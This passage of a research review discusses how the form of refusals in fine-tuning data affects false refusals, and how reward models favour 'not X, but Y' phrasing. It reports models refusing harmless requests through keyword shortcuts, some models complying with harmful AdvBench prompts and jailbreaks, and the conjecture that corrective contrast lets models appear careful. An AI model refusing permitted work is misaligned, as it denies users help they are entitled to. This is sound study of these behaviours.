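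The strict rule agreed well with the human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). However, all the answers in this check came from a model trained on rationales alone, the kind least likely to apologize. The rule could still overcount false refusals by models that learned to open with "I'm sorry".

### How the models answered

The table shows the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B complied with after each kind of training. High numbers are better for harmless prompts and low numbers for harmful ones.

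| Form of the refusals in training | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement in the middle | 58% | 52% | 3% | 3% |
| Statement at the end | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Generic rationale only | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
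| Request-specific rationale only | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the refusal statement raised compliance with harmless XSTest prompts from 39% to 71%, and naming the action in the rationale raised it to 80%. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% and 5% respectively, a difference of only three or four answers in a set of 100 prompts. Across all four base models, harmful answers rose from 7 in 400 with the statement to 18 with rationales alone and 24 with request-specific rationales, which suggests a small but real loss of safety. When Kim and Kim used GPT-5.1 as the judge, the three counts were only 2, 4 and 6.

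Removing the refusal statement did not raise average compliance with jailbreak prompts. Across four jailbreak benchmarks, Llama complied with an average of 21% of harmful requests after training on statement and rationale, 20% after rationales alone and 25% after statements alone. The rationale-only average was also one percentage point below the statement-and-rationale average for each of the other three models. Kim and Kim did not run the request-specific models on these benchmarks, so the version with the fewest false refusals has been tested less thoroughly for safety.

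The pattern holds beyond the main experiment. Removing the statement raised XSTest compliance from 50% to 75% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 42% to 79% in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The pattern also appears without training. Kim and Kim put five example answers, three of them refusals, in the prompt of the base Llama model. The model complied with 52% of harmless prompts when the refusals had statements and rationales, and with 81% when they had only rationales.

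The results of training on refusal statements alone got much worse with more data of the same kind. Llama's compliance fell from 48% with 256 refusals to 16% with 2,048. When it trained on rationales alone, compliance stayed near 70%.

The released chat versions of the four models refuse fewer harmless XSTest prompts than their experimental counterparts, but some also comply with many more harmful requests. Mistral's chat model complied with 96% of the harmless prompts, but also with 69% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 78% of those in MaliciousInstruct. Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 85% of the harmless prompts and only 7% and 4% of the harmful requests. The experimental Llama's 39% therefore shows how a small set of uniform refusals can affect a base model, but it doesn't measure how often people meet false refusals in practice.

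### Position, prefix and wording

Deleting the statement removes words as well as a pattern, so Kim and Kim also varied the pattern in other ways. In the simplest variation, they moved the statement from the start of the refusal to the end and changed little else. This raised XSTest compliance by 21 points for Llama and by 10 to 24 points for the other three models. A model writes from left to right, so an opening statement commits it to refusing before it has written any reason.

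In another test, they replaced the refusal statement before each rationale with "Thank you for asking!" They also tried replacing the usual refusal statements with fifteen handwritten ones, some formal, some brief and some empathetic. The table gives compliance with harmless XSTest prompts for all four base models.

| Form of the refusals in training | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
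| Usual statement, then rationale | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 55% | 51% | 54% |
| Fifteen varied statements, then rationale | 55% | 63% | 44% | 43% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |

The polite prefix contains no refusal, yet it caused a 27-point drop in Llama, compared with 32 points for the refusal statement. In Qwen, the drops were 11 and 28 points. The strict judging rule can't explain the prefix's effect, because the prefix is not an apology. When a user asked how to fix a cracked pipe, one model trained with the prefix thanked the user, warned that pipes can be dangerous and recommended a plumber. The model trained on bare rationales explained how to use epoxy putty.

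The interpretation of the prefix result depends on which answers had the prefix. Kim and Kim write that they added it to all responses in the rationale-only dataset, which seems to mean the 256 safety answers and not the 1,024 general ones. If so, "Thank you for asking!" appeared only before answers that withheld help, and the model could learn it as a sign of refusal. The result would then show that any fixed opening can become a refusal formula if only refusals use it, but not that fixed openings cause false refusals in general. Training another model with the prefix on every answer, including the general ones, would distinguish between the two explanations.

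Varying the statement's wording closed half the gap in Llama, from 39% to 55%, but did nothing for Gemma. It also made some models comply with more harmful requests, which tests on harmless prompts can't detect. Compliance with AdvBench rose from 1% to 10% in Mistral and from 1% to 6% in Gemma. All fifteen statements still do the same thing at the same point in the answer, so varying only the wording is probably too shallow a change.

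#### One word at a time

To test whether models learn to associate the statement with particular words, Kim and Kim chose five words that often appear in both harmful and harmless prompts: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained a separate model for each word. In its training data, about 51 of the 256 refusals responded to requests containing that word, and only those included a statement. The rest gave only a rationale. They then tested each model on 50 harmless queries for every word.

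When the statement accompanied "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless "shoot" queries fell from 88% to 72%, while its compliance with "drug" and "kill" queries changed by no more than two points. Compliance with queries containing the targeted word fell by 6 to 28 points in all 20 combinations of the four base models and five words. These results are the most direct evidence that a model can associate a refusal formula with a single word.

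However, the statement can also reduce compliance on queries that contain other words. On average, Llama's compliance fell by about 14 points for the targeted word and by two or three for the others. But compliance with harmless "money" queries fell from 60% to 42% in each of the four Llama models whose statement was tied to a different word. The statement may spread most easily to prompts that the model already tended to refuse.

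*Which Words a Model Fears* examines the same question by changing the prompt. The researchers took prompts that eight models had all answered and appended one harm-related word that had nothing to do with the request. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model. In another test, they took harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused and appended the ten words that most strongly activated a refusal signal in that model. Refusals rose by 37 points compared with neutral words. But in nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of the request, so some may be misreadings of an odd prompt.

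The same problem occurs with ordinary sentences. Al Hasan and Biswas quote a message from someone who is proud to be Jewish and loves their people. Llama-3-8B declined to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory, which has nothing to do with what the person wrote.

### Did the rewriting change only the form?

One of Kim and Kim's training examples asks the model to describe what happens if you put a fork in a microwave. The full refusal declines to give instructions, then explains that the metal can cause sparks, damage the oven and start a fire. Without the refusal statement, that explanation answers the question, so the example now shows the model helping instead of refusing.

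Kim and Kim do not count how many of the 256 examples are like this. Each one would teach the rationale-only model to answer a question that sounds dangerous, which changes content as well as form. The tests of position and varied wording avoid this problem because every answer still refuses, and the prefix test avoids it because both versions contain the same rationales. In these three tests, the effect of form on Llama was between 16 and 27 points, so the 32 points from deleting the statement may somewhat overestimate it.

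Using a language model to rewrite the answers adds more uncertainty. Kim and Kim instructed it to keep the original wording where possible but to write a statement or an explanation if one was missing. In the sample, 34 of the 256 original answers did not match the usual pattern, so the model may have had to supply a part for roughly one answer in eight. For the statement-only version, the model had to choose the strongest and most generic wording when an answer contained several refusals, which would make those statements more uniform than the originals. Kim and Kim publish the instructions and some rewritten examples but do not report how often a rewrite altered a reason.

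Length can't account for the different effects of rationales and statements, even though rationales alone averaged 361 characters and statements alone only 89. Kim and Kim also trained models on just the first sentence of each rationale, which averaged 98 characters. Llama then complied with 74% of harmless XSTest prompts, slightly more than with full rationales. The longest refusals, which contained both a statement and a rationale, had an effect closer to that of the short statements.

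Adding "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts barely helped the models trained with refusal statements. Llama's compliance rose only from 39% to 41%. A general instruction to reason evidently doesn't undo the habit of refusing.

Both the generic and the request-specific versions in the experiment lack a refusal statement, so it is unclear whether a specific reason would reduce false refusals if the usual "I'm sorry, but I can't" still came first. This matters because many developers will want their models' refusals to be explicit.

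### How certain the model is of its first word

Kim and Kim also examined what the models do just before they begin to answer. They measured the entropy of the first token,

$$H_1 = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v),$$

where *p*(*v*) is the probability that the answer begins with token *v*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the first token and rises as it spreads probability over more options.

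| Prompts | Trained on statement and rationale | Trained on rationale only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (AdvBench) | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| Harmless but suspicious (XSTest) | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary (AlpacaEval) | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The figures are for Llama. The low value for harmful prompts is expected because nearly all the training answers to such prompts began the same way. The XSTest row, which covers harmless but suspicious prompts, is more informative. After training with the statement, entropy at the start of the answer was much lower on these prompts than on ordinary ones, presumably because the model had learned the same opening for anything that looked dangerous. Entropy doesn't show which word the model favored, so this interpretation relies on the refusals in the main experiment.

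To find out which words in the prompt produced this certainty, Kim and Kim replaced the model's representation of one prompt token at a time with a neutral one, the average representation of blank space, and recalculated the entropy. A large change means the first word of the answer depended on the replaced token.

In a manual review of results for 79 XSTest prompts, the tokens that most influenced the model trained on rationales were meaningful parts of the request in 78 cases. For the model trained on statements and rationales, the tokens were meaningful in 7 cases, risky words such as "kill" in 48 and uninformative in 24. The results for 74 OKTest prompts were similar.

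The contrast is so large that sorting errors could hardly reverse it. But Kim and Kim do not explain how they chose the prompts or whether the people doing the sorting knew which model they were looking at. If Kim and Kim favoured prompts that only one of the models refused, the contrast would be larger than for a typical prompt.

### Avoiding a shortcut is not the same as moral judgment

Together, the position, keyword and attribution results provide strong evidence that a fixed refusal statement encourages a shortcut, but much less evidence about moral judgment. To tell "kill a Python process" from "kill a person", a model mainly has to know what the words mean. It doesn't have to weigh one person's interests against another's, and the harmful prompts in AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are plain enough that they seldom require it to.

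The scoring also doesn't measure the quality of the reasons. Asked how to blow up a house, the Llama model trained on rationales replied that it was illegal and dangerous, then suggested that a user with problems at home contact a licensed professional, and this counted as a correct refusal. The advice fits a home repair question better than a request to blow up a house, and the model seems to have learned a standard ending for refusals along with the standard reasons. Training on rationales may have replaced one template with another that happens to cause fewer false refusals.

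The benefit of request-specific rationales is open to a similar doubt. A model trained on "Counterfeiting money is illegal" might learn why counterfeiting is wrong, or it might learn that the word "counterfeiting" matters more than "money", which would be enough to answer harmless questions about money. Kim and Kim did not test pairs of requests in which one fact changes whether the model should refuse, so their results can't show which the model learned.

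### What an apology does to a base model

The probability of a response can be split into two parts, as Wang and colleagues do in their study of opening words:

$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c),$$

where *x* is the prompt, *c* the opening and *y* the rest of the response. In a false refusal of the usual kind, the model first has to choose an apologetic opening for a harmless prompt and then continue with a refusal. Wang and colleagues' experiment with a supplied apology measures only the second step.

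Without a supplied opening, the base version of Olmo 3 refused 56% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and 5.5% of the safe ones. When the response began with a supplied apology, the model refused about 99% of the unsafe prompts and 89% of the safe ones. The classifier graded each response with the supplied apology included, which may have inflated both of these figures. Two Qwen3 base models showed a similar pattern.

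A base model already tends to continue an apology into a refusal. It probably learned this from its earlier training data, in which the researchers found 1,800 documents with a paragraph that begins "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". Fine-tuning on a fixed refusal statement would therefore only have to make the apology more likely after suspicious words, and the existing tendency would produce the rest of the refusal. This fits the near-certain first words in Kim and Kim's models, though nobody has tested the two steps together in one model.

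Other openings can make refusals more selective. Olmo 3 refused 82% of the unsafe prompts and only 4% of the safe ones when its response began with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", the same opening that improved its mathematics. In Wang and colleagues' examples, the model first considers what the user is asking. But this opening made the Qwen3 models refuse fewer unsafe prompts, so its effect depends on what each model has learned to associate with it.

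A refusal opening does not always lead to a refusal. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied factual questions that small chat models often answer wrongly when they should admit ignorance. When forced to begin with a typical refusal opening, Qwen3-1.7B fully refused only about a third of the time and otherwise went back to answering the question. These openings mostly began with "As" rather than an apology, and the questions were factual, not harmful. A model that opens with an apology to a suspicious request may be less likely to go on to answer it, but the result is still a reason not to infer from a model's first words whether it will refuse.

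### Refusal style inside the model

The evidence so far comes from what models write, but researchers have also looked for representations of refusal style inside models. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large collection. They work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

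Kazei broke down the signal in Qwen3-1.7B that precedes a refusal to answer a factual question. The features included one for the stock opening and others for apology, hedging and official-sounding language, all of which are features of register. Kazei concludes that the signal controls how the answer opens and not the knowledge behind it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. Some were refusals of harmful requests, and others were refusals of requests that were incomplete, were beyond the model's abilities or treated it as a human. For each kind, the researchers computed a direction by averaging the model's internal states over prompts that call for that refusal and subtracting the average over harmless prompts. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically between 0.4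 and 0.6. It would be close to 1 if all refusals had the same internal basis. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

To see what the directions had in common, Joad and colleagues scored each feature *j* by

$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refused}) - f_j(\text{answered}),$$

where *f<sub>j</sub>* is the share of prompts on which the feature is active. They calculated it for prompts that the model had rightly refused and harmless ones that it had answered. A small core of features scored highly for all kinds of refusal. Beside it were many features specific to one or a few kinds, such as those that accompany curt replies of the "I don't understand" type or the legal disclaimers in refusals to give professional advice.

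These features reflect more than style. A language model helped name them, and many of the names describe the request, such as harassment, illicit content or a task that needs images. Some shared features have a name about harm in one dataset and about the model's abilities in another. Prompts that call for a legal disclaimer also tend to be about law, so a refusal's style is hard to separate from its topic.

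Recognizing harm may also be a separate process from writing a refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which the internal difference between harmful and harmless prompts is clearest in the middle layers. The change that accompanies a refusal grows in the late layers and points in an almost unrelated direction (cosine similarity of at most 0.10). Training such a model on a fixed sentence could reinforce how it writes refusals without improving how it recognizes harm.

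Kim and Kim's models would be well suited to testing this, because they come from the same base models and differ mainly in the form of 256 answers. If the model trained on the fixed statement showed stronger features for apology than the one trained on rationales, but separated harmful from harmless prompts no better, it would have learned a way of speaking but little about harm.

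## Does training reward "not X, but Y"?

Researchers have traced corrective contrast, in which a writer rejects one alternative and asserts another, more closely through training than any other discourse pattern. Two studies from October 2026 counted it in models' writing, in preference data and across training stages, and tested whether reward models favour it. Almost all their data are general, consisting of answers to everyday prompts, research papers, and preference pairs about ordinary tasks. Neither study examined a dataset of corrections. Their results are therefore evidence about whether training tends to reward the pattern, but they don't show how common it is in safety data.

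Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y*, which corresponds to "not X, but Y". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied English, chiefly "rather than" in papers on language technology. They also counted "instead of", "X, not Y" and "not X but Y", which all express the PDTB's Substitution sense. They included "not only X but Y" as well, which keeps X and adds to it.

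### When does a context need a correction?

A writer who answers a false claim has good reason to use "not X, but Y", so a count of the form can't show whether a model overuses it. Peng and colleagues wrote a decision tree that sorts each use by what it contributes. An annotator reads the whole answer and asks up to six questions in order:

1. Does the sentence conflict with the facts or contradict itself?
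2. Does it attribute a view to someone who doesn't hold it?
3. Does rejecting X confuse the reader, for example by obscuring what a word refers to?
4. Do X and Y form a genuine rejection and replacement?
5. Does anything in the context, apart from the contrast itself, give a reason to exclude X?
6. Does the correction settle something that is still open?

A use is defective if the answer to any of questions 1 to 3 is yes. It is optional, meaning correct but unnecessary, if the answer to any of questions 4 to 6 is no. Any other use is substantive.

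The researchers' example is "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O", said of a computer slowed by its disk. They classify this same wording differently depending on what came before it. If the user has reported that a faster processor didn't help, the sentence is substantive. If nobody has mentioned the processor, it fails question 5, and the researchers call it unlicensed. If the answer has already ruled out the processor, it fails question 6 and is redundant.

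Two sports texts from the study show how fine the distinction between substantive and unlicensed uses can be. In a victory speech, a swimmer with a history of injury recalls the mornings of the past years rather than the moment of touching the wall. This use is substantive because the win makes that moment an obvious thing to remember, and the injury is a reason to look past it. A commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title says the title isn't about finally winning and calls it a redemption. This use is unlicensed because nobody had reduced the title to winning.

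In correction data, the user usually states or implies X. If a user writes that antibiotics cure flu, "Flu is not a bacterial infection but a viral one" is substantive. In an answer about how long flu lasts, the same sentence is probably unlicensed, because the user never suggested that flu is bacterial. A high count of "not X, but Y" in correction data would therefore mainly reflect the corrections themselves. The share of unlicensed uses in a model's other answers would better show whether the form had spread to answers where there is nothing to correct.

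Ethical advice is harder to judge. The invented refusal about a sister's messages contained the sentence "What matters here is not whether you mean well, but whether she has a say." The user had only said they were worried, and annotators could reasonably disagree about whether that raises the question of good intentions. In the study, two annotators with a background in linguistics independently labelled 100 uses as substantive, optional or defective, and agreed on 77. They agreed on 66 when they also had to choose the question that decided the matter.

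### How often models use the form

Peng and colleagues gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models, from the GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM and Qwen families. The models used the construction between 2.38 times (GLM) and 8.68 times (DeepSeek) per 10,000 Chinese characters. The rate in human texts was 0.942, so the models' rates were 2.5 to 9.2 times as high. These multiples are rough because the human texts, which include medical answers, exam solutions and student essays, were written for other prompts and contained only 38 uses.

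The researchers classified 307 uses of "not X, but Y" by models and found 52.8% optional, 45.9% substantive and 1.3% (four uses) defective. Most of the optional uses were redundant (86) or unlicensed (74). Models therefore seldom use the form wrongly, but about half the time the context doesn't need it. Human writers did somewhat better, with 21 substantive uses out of 33, but that sample is small, and a program labelled it without the human review that the models' uses received.

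The English study compares 4,744 papers from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026. "Rather than" rose from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words, about sevenfold. "X, not Y" rose from 0.049 to 0.201, and its true rise was steeper because most of the 2019 matches were false positives. "Instead of" fell from 0.165 to 0.105, so not every contrastive phrase became more common.

Because nobody knows how much of any 2026 paper a model wrote, Zamaraeva and colleagues had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. For 200 papers from 2019, GPT-6-sol used "rather than" 1.98 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the originals. GPT-4o, from 2024, used it 0.08 times, so the habit is evidently recent, at least in this family of models.

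Two of the researchers also labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing which papers the uses came from. One found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying and the other 8.3%, while almost none of the 2019 uses annoyed either of them. Only 19 uses annoyed both. A 2026 paper contains about eight uses on average, so the researchers estimate that roughly half of the 2026 papers contain at least one that would annoy a given annotator.

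#### Genre and detection errors

The comparison text matters a great deal, as a smaller study illustrates. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted three forms of corrective contrast in English texts by people and by three Claude models. People used them 1.2 times per 10,000 words in encyclopedia articles and 17.2 times in argumentative essays. For each genre *g*, Boggia divides the models' density by the human density:

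$$\mathrm{EI}_g = \frac{D_g}{H_g}.$$

This index was about 2.2 for speeches (33.5 against 14.9) and 0.2 for informal questions and answers (1.3 against 8.2). In the other genres, the difference could easily be due to chance. Even these two results would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing seven genres.

The program that finds the form is another source of error. Boggia checked an Italian version of it by hand and found that 82% of its matches in model-written text were correct, but only 17% of those in human text, where "not" and "but" often occur together for other reasons. If the English version made the same errors, the true densities in informal answers would be about 1.1 for models and 1.4 for people, and the measured difference would nearly disappear. For speeches they would be about 27 and 2.5, nearly an elevenfold difference, which is about five times the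 measured ratio. An auditor who compares refusals with other answers faces the same problem of unequal error rates.

### Which answers did raters choose?

Preference optimization could spread the form if raters tend to choose answers that contain it. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested this in four public datasets of answer pairs. For a pair of answers *a* and *b*, they modelled the probability that raters chose *a* as

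$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(t_a - t_b) + \gamma\,(\log \ell_a - \log \ell_b)\big),$$

where *t* is 1 if the answer contains the form and 0 if it doesn't, and ℓ is its length. The odds ratio is *e*<sup>β</sup>. Suppose two answers are equally long and only one contains the form. An odds ratio of 1.37 means that raters would choose that answer about 58% of the time, and an odds ratio of 0.81 means about 45%.

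| Form | HelpSteer2 (people rated) | HelpSteer3 (people rated) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o rated) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4 rated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| "not only… but" | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| "X, not Y" | 1.14 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 1.24 |
| "not X but Y" | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| "instead of" | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The direction of the preference depends on the wording and the rater. People favoured answers with "rather than" more clearly than the GPT models did. The GPT models slightly disfavoured "not X but Y" and "instead of", and every group of raters favoured the emphatic "not only… but". These effects are small for a single pair, but training on hundreds of thousands of pairs could turn a small preference into a habit.

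The analysis adjusts only for length, so answers that contain a form may differ in other ways that raters like. The figures for "not X but Y" may also include false matches. The researchers searched with fixed text patterns and checked them on research papers, where 84% of the 2026 matches for this form were correct. Chat answers contain many concessions such as "I do not have that file, but I can explain the format". If the pattern matched some of these, the low value in Tülu 3 could partly reflect raters' dislike of answers that decline a request. All the checked matches for "rather than" were correct, so it doesn't have this problem.

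### Do reward models and judges prefer it?

Comparing two versions of the same answer removes most of these other differences. Peng and colleagues took answers that contained the construction and rewrote the sentence in two ways, once as "Y, not X" and once with only Y. Five reward models then scored all the versions.

Even where the correction was optional, three of the five reward models (FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias) scored the original order higher in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. ArmoRM had a weaker tendency in the same direction, and InternLM2 tended to score the reversed order higher. The pattern in the first three models remained when the researchers kept only pairs with equal scores for general quality, although this left at most 52 untied comparisons per model.

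Both of these versions reject X, so the result concerns the order of the parts and doesn't show that rejecting X raises the reward. Deleting the rejected alternative tests this more directly. In the pairs with equal quality scores, FsfairX and Skywork gave the original a higher reward than the shortened version about 69% of the time, and OffsetBias did so about 53% of the time. But the shortened version also contains less information, and reward models tend to give longer answers higher rewards.

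Zamaraeva and colleagues controlled for length. They took 424 sentences with "rather than" from research papers and made two more versions of each, one without the clause and one with a neutral clause of the same length in its place. An invented example would be:

- **Original:** We report the median rather than the mean.
- **Replaced:** We report the median across every test set.
- **Deleted:** We report the median.

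Four Skywork reward models all scored the original above the version with the clause deleted. Adding the neutral clause instead produced 54% to 70% of that gain, so most of the gain came from having more text. But the original still scored higher than the neutral version in 67% to 71% of cases, and differences in how positive the sentences sounded did not explain this.

That remaining advantage may reflect better-fitting clauses rather than a preference for contrast. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one neutral clause for each sentence, and a clause that an author chose for its context may be better than one that a model added later. For sentences from 2019 papers, only two of the four reward models clearly preferred the original to the neutral version. For three of the four, the "rather than" clause also raised the score more in sentences that had annoyed one of the annotators. The reward models may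 therefore favour the recent, overused kind of "rather than", but the 2019 sample had only 90 sentences.

#### Judges that don't notice the need

A good judge should mind the loss of a correction more when the context needs it. Peng and colleagues tested two general-purpose models as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol. Each judge compared the original answer with the version that kept only Y, once in each order. The researchers converted each verdict to a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a strong preference for the original and 0.5 is a tie. They then subtracted the average score for unlicensed uses from the average for substantive ones:

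$$\mathrm{FS} = \bar p_{\text{substantive}} - \bar p_{\text{unlicensed}}.$$

For Claude this was 0.632 − 0.630, or 0.002. It mildly preferred the original, about equally whether or not the context supported the correction. GPT-6.1-sol was close to neutral, averaging 0.519 for unlicensed uses, and also made no distinction. In one comparison, the judge called the sentence about Messi "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it read smoothly and passionately.

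This result is more troubling for safety data than the high densities, because developers often use models as judges to label preference pairs. If a judge doesn't distinguish correcting the user's error from correcting an error nobody made, a model can't learn the difference from the judge's labels.

### Why do the two studies disagree about Tülu 3?

Both studies examined Tülu 3 and reached seemingly opposite results. Peng and colleagues found the Mandarin form more often in the answers raters chose, and more often in the model's own answers after DPO. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that answers with "not X but Y" were less likely to be chosen, and they saw no rise in its use from one training stage to the next.

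| | Peng and colleagues | Zamaraeva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Mandarin | English |
| Preference data, before adjusting for length | Form in 86 chosen and 75 rejected answers | Not reported |
| Preference data, adjusted for length | Odds ratio 0.947 (95% interval 0.673 to 1.332) | Odds ratio 0.81 for "not X but Y", 1.09 for "rather than" |
| Task for the trained models | 1,061 general prompts | Research papers from 91 titles and abstracts |
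| Forms counted in the models' writing | *bushi X, ershi Y* | "rather than" and "X, not Y" |
| Stages compared | Base, SFT, DPO | SFT, DPO, final model |
| Result | Small rise at each stage | "Rather than" in 14, 18 and 16 papers |

The preference data don't really conflict, because the Mandarin data can't show whether raters liked the form, disliked it or ignored it. Only 161 answers among 271,958 pairs contain it. If a coin toss had decided whether each of those answers was chosen or rejected, the two counts would differ by 11 or more about four times in ten. After adjustment for length, the apparent preference becomes an odds ratio slightly below 1, with an interval that includes both of the English values.

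Peng and colleagues found a larger gap in the preference data for OLMo 2, where 253 chosen and 200 rejected answers contain the form. Adjusted for length, the odds ratio is 1.040, and its interval again includes 1. OLMo 2's data contain nearly all of Tülu 3's prompts, so this result adds little independent support.

The results for training stages conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things. Zamaraeva and colleagues did not count "not X but Y" in the papers that the Tülu models wrote, so they did not directly test the form that rose in Mandarin. That rise was tiny. Tülu 3 gained 0.154 uses per 10,000 characters between SFT and DPO, or one more use in about 65,000 characters. The English counts are also small, with only 20 to 30 uses of "rather than" across all the first drafts from each stage. DPO could have slightly raised the Mandarin form in everyday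 answers and left English "rather than" unchanged in research papers, or both results could be noise.

In all five open model families in the Mandarin study, the density of "not X, but Y" was higher after SFT than in the base model. That consistency is some evidence of a real effect, but results from two families weaken it. Excluding answers cut off by the length limit reverses the rise in OLMo 2, and much of the density in MiMo comes from a few answers that repeat the form. Ten of the twelve open models used the construction at roughly half the human rate or less. SFT and DPO may increase these models' use of it, but not to the excess found in commercial models.

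This may be partly because GPT-4o wrote many of the safety answers in Tülu 3's SFT data, and GPT-4o used "rather than" no more often than writers did in 2019. A developer who generated the same data with a newer model would probably give the student model many more examples to copy. Auditors should therefore record which model wrote each answer, since findings about Tülu 3 may not apply to datasets written by newer models.

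### What does an instruction to be honest do?

The best causal evidence in either study comes from the way UltraFeedback happened to be built. Each of its 256,000 answers was generated with a randomly chosen principle, such as helpfulness, honesty or truthfulness, added to the system prompt. Because the principles were assigned at random, differences in wording between answers given different principles are caused by the instruction. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared each principle with helpfulness, adjusting for length, the model and the source of the prompt.

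| Form | Honesty | Stating a confidence level | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | 1.15 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| "not X but Y" | 1.34 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| "instead of" | 1.13 | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| "not only… but" | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

If each construction appeared in 10% of answers under the helpfulness principle, "not X but Y" would appear in about 13% under the honesty principle (odds ratio 1.34) and "not only… but" in about 7% (odds ratio 0.68). The researchers conclude that a general request for honesty shifts models from amplifying claims to correcting or disowning them.

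Under the honesty principle, models are supposed to admit uncertainty, which can lead to sentences such as "I do not know the exact date, but it was probably in spring". The search pattern may have counted some of these concessions as corrections. The result for "rather than" is more reliable but much smaller. "Not only… but" is rarer under all three principles than under helpfulness, so a second possible explanation for its fall is that an instruction to be helpful makes models more emphatic.

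The answers also come from models from 2023 or earlier, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the instruction was in the prompt. It is an open question whether training a model to be honest has the same effect.

### Does one form replace another in revision?

If a developer removes "rather than" from a dataset, a model may express the same contrast in other words. Zamaraeva and colleagues found signs of this when models revised their own papers after a critical review by GPT-4o. In GPT-6-sol's revisions of papers based on 2019 abstracts, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 uses per 1,000 words, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77, so the two forms together became more common.

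Direct replacement explains little of this kind of shift, at least in the three Claude models, the only ones for which the researchers matched individual sentences. When revising their drafts, these models removed "rather than" from 158 sentences but replaced it with another contrast form in only 29. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 used "X, not Y" more often after revision mainly because they added new sentences containing it, and neither reduced its overall rate of "rather than". An audit should count all the contrast forms together, because a fall in one could hide a rise in another.

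Revision also added disavowals, in which writers name a stronger claim and decline to make it, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Two language models classified the uses, and a use counted only if both agreed. Disavowals made up 11% of the uses in Claude's first drafts and 23% in its revisions. For GPT-6-sol, the share rose from 6% to 26%.

The prompt probably contributed to this rise, because it told the models to adapt their claims and limitations "honestly" when a reviewer asked for experiments they couldn't run. The revisions in Constitutional AI could gain disavowals in a similar way, though nobody has counted them.

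### A cheap way to appear careful?

Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that corrective contrast is a side effect of training models to seem honest and well calibrated (as confident as the evidence justifies). Naming a cruder claim and rejecting it makes a writer look careful and takes only a few words. A rater comparing two short answers may reward that appearance once per answer but never sees the same move eight times in a paper, so the preference data contain no penalty for repetition.

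The honesty instruction and the disavowals in revised papers fit this account. Asking models to state a confidence level made "rather than" less common, which also fits, since an explicit number makes an indirect sign of caution less necessary. But the preference data fit it poorly. In UltraFeedback, the GPT-4 judge rated honesty among other qualities, yet answers with "rather than" did no better than answers without it.

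Boggia also blames preference training, but for almost the opposite reason: raters like answers that sound confident, as emphatic corrections do. The high density in speeches fits this explanation better than one based on caution. Each explanation could be true of different uses, since "a hypothesis rather than a proof" weakens a claim and "a journey rather than a course" inflates one. Boggia did not compare base models with trained ones, so that study can't test either explanation.

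A rival explanation involves reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes out solutions to problems with checkable answers and training reinforces the solutions that succeed. *It's Not Just X. It's Y*, a May 2026 essay from Cybernetic Forests, gives the example of two friends trying to remember when they saw a strange dog. They rule out Thursday because one of them was away, and Wednesday because the party they were walking to was on Friday. Each rejection brings them closer to the answer. If rejecting wrong answers this way helps a model solve problems, training would make it more frequent, and the habit could spread to the model's ordinary prose. The essay presents this as a suspicion and has no data.

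Tülu 3's final model went through this kind of training and used "rather than" no more often than the version before it. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because Tülu 3 is a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. Among the GPT models, the two that reason before answering use "rather than" far more often than GPT-4o, which fits the essay's prediction, but their training presumably differed in many other ways.

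Peng and colleagues found that half of the redundant uses of the form came in about the last 14% of the answer, often after words that introduce a summary. A model working towards a solution would reject alternatives before reaching its conclusion, so these late uses look more like emphasis than reasoning. To test the essay's idea properly, researchers could count the form separately in the reasoning and final answers of a model that writes out its reasoning, such as Olmo 3 Think, before and after this stage of training.

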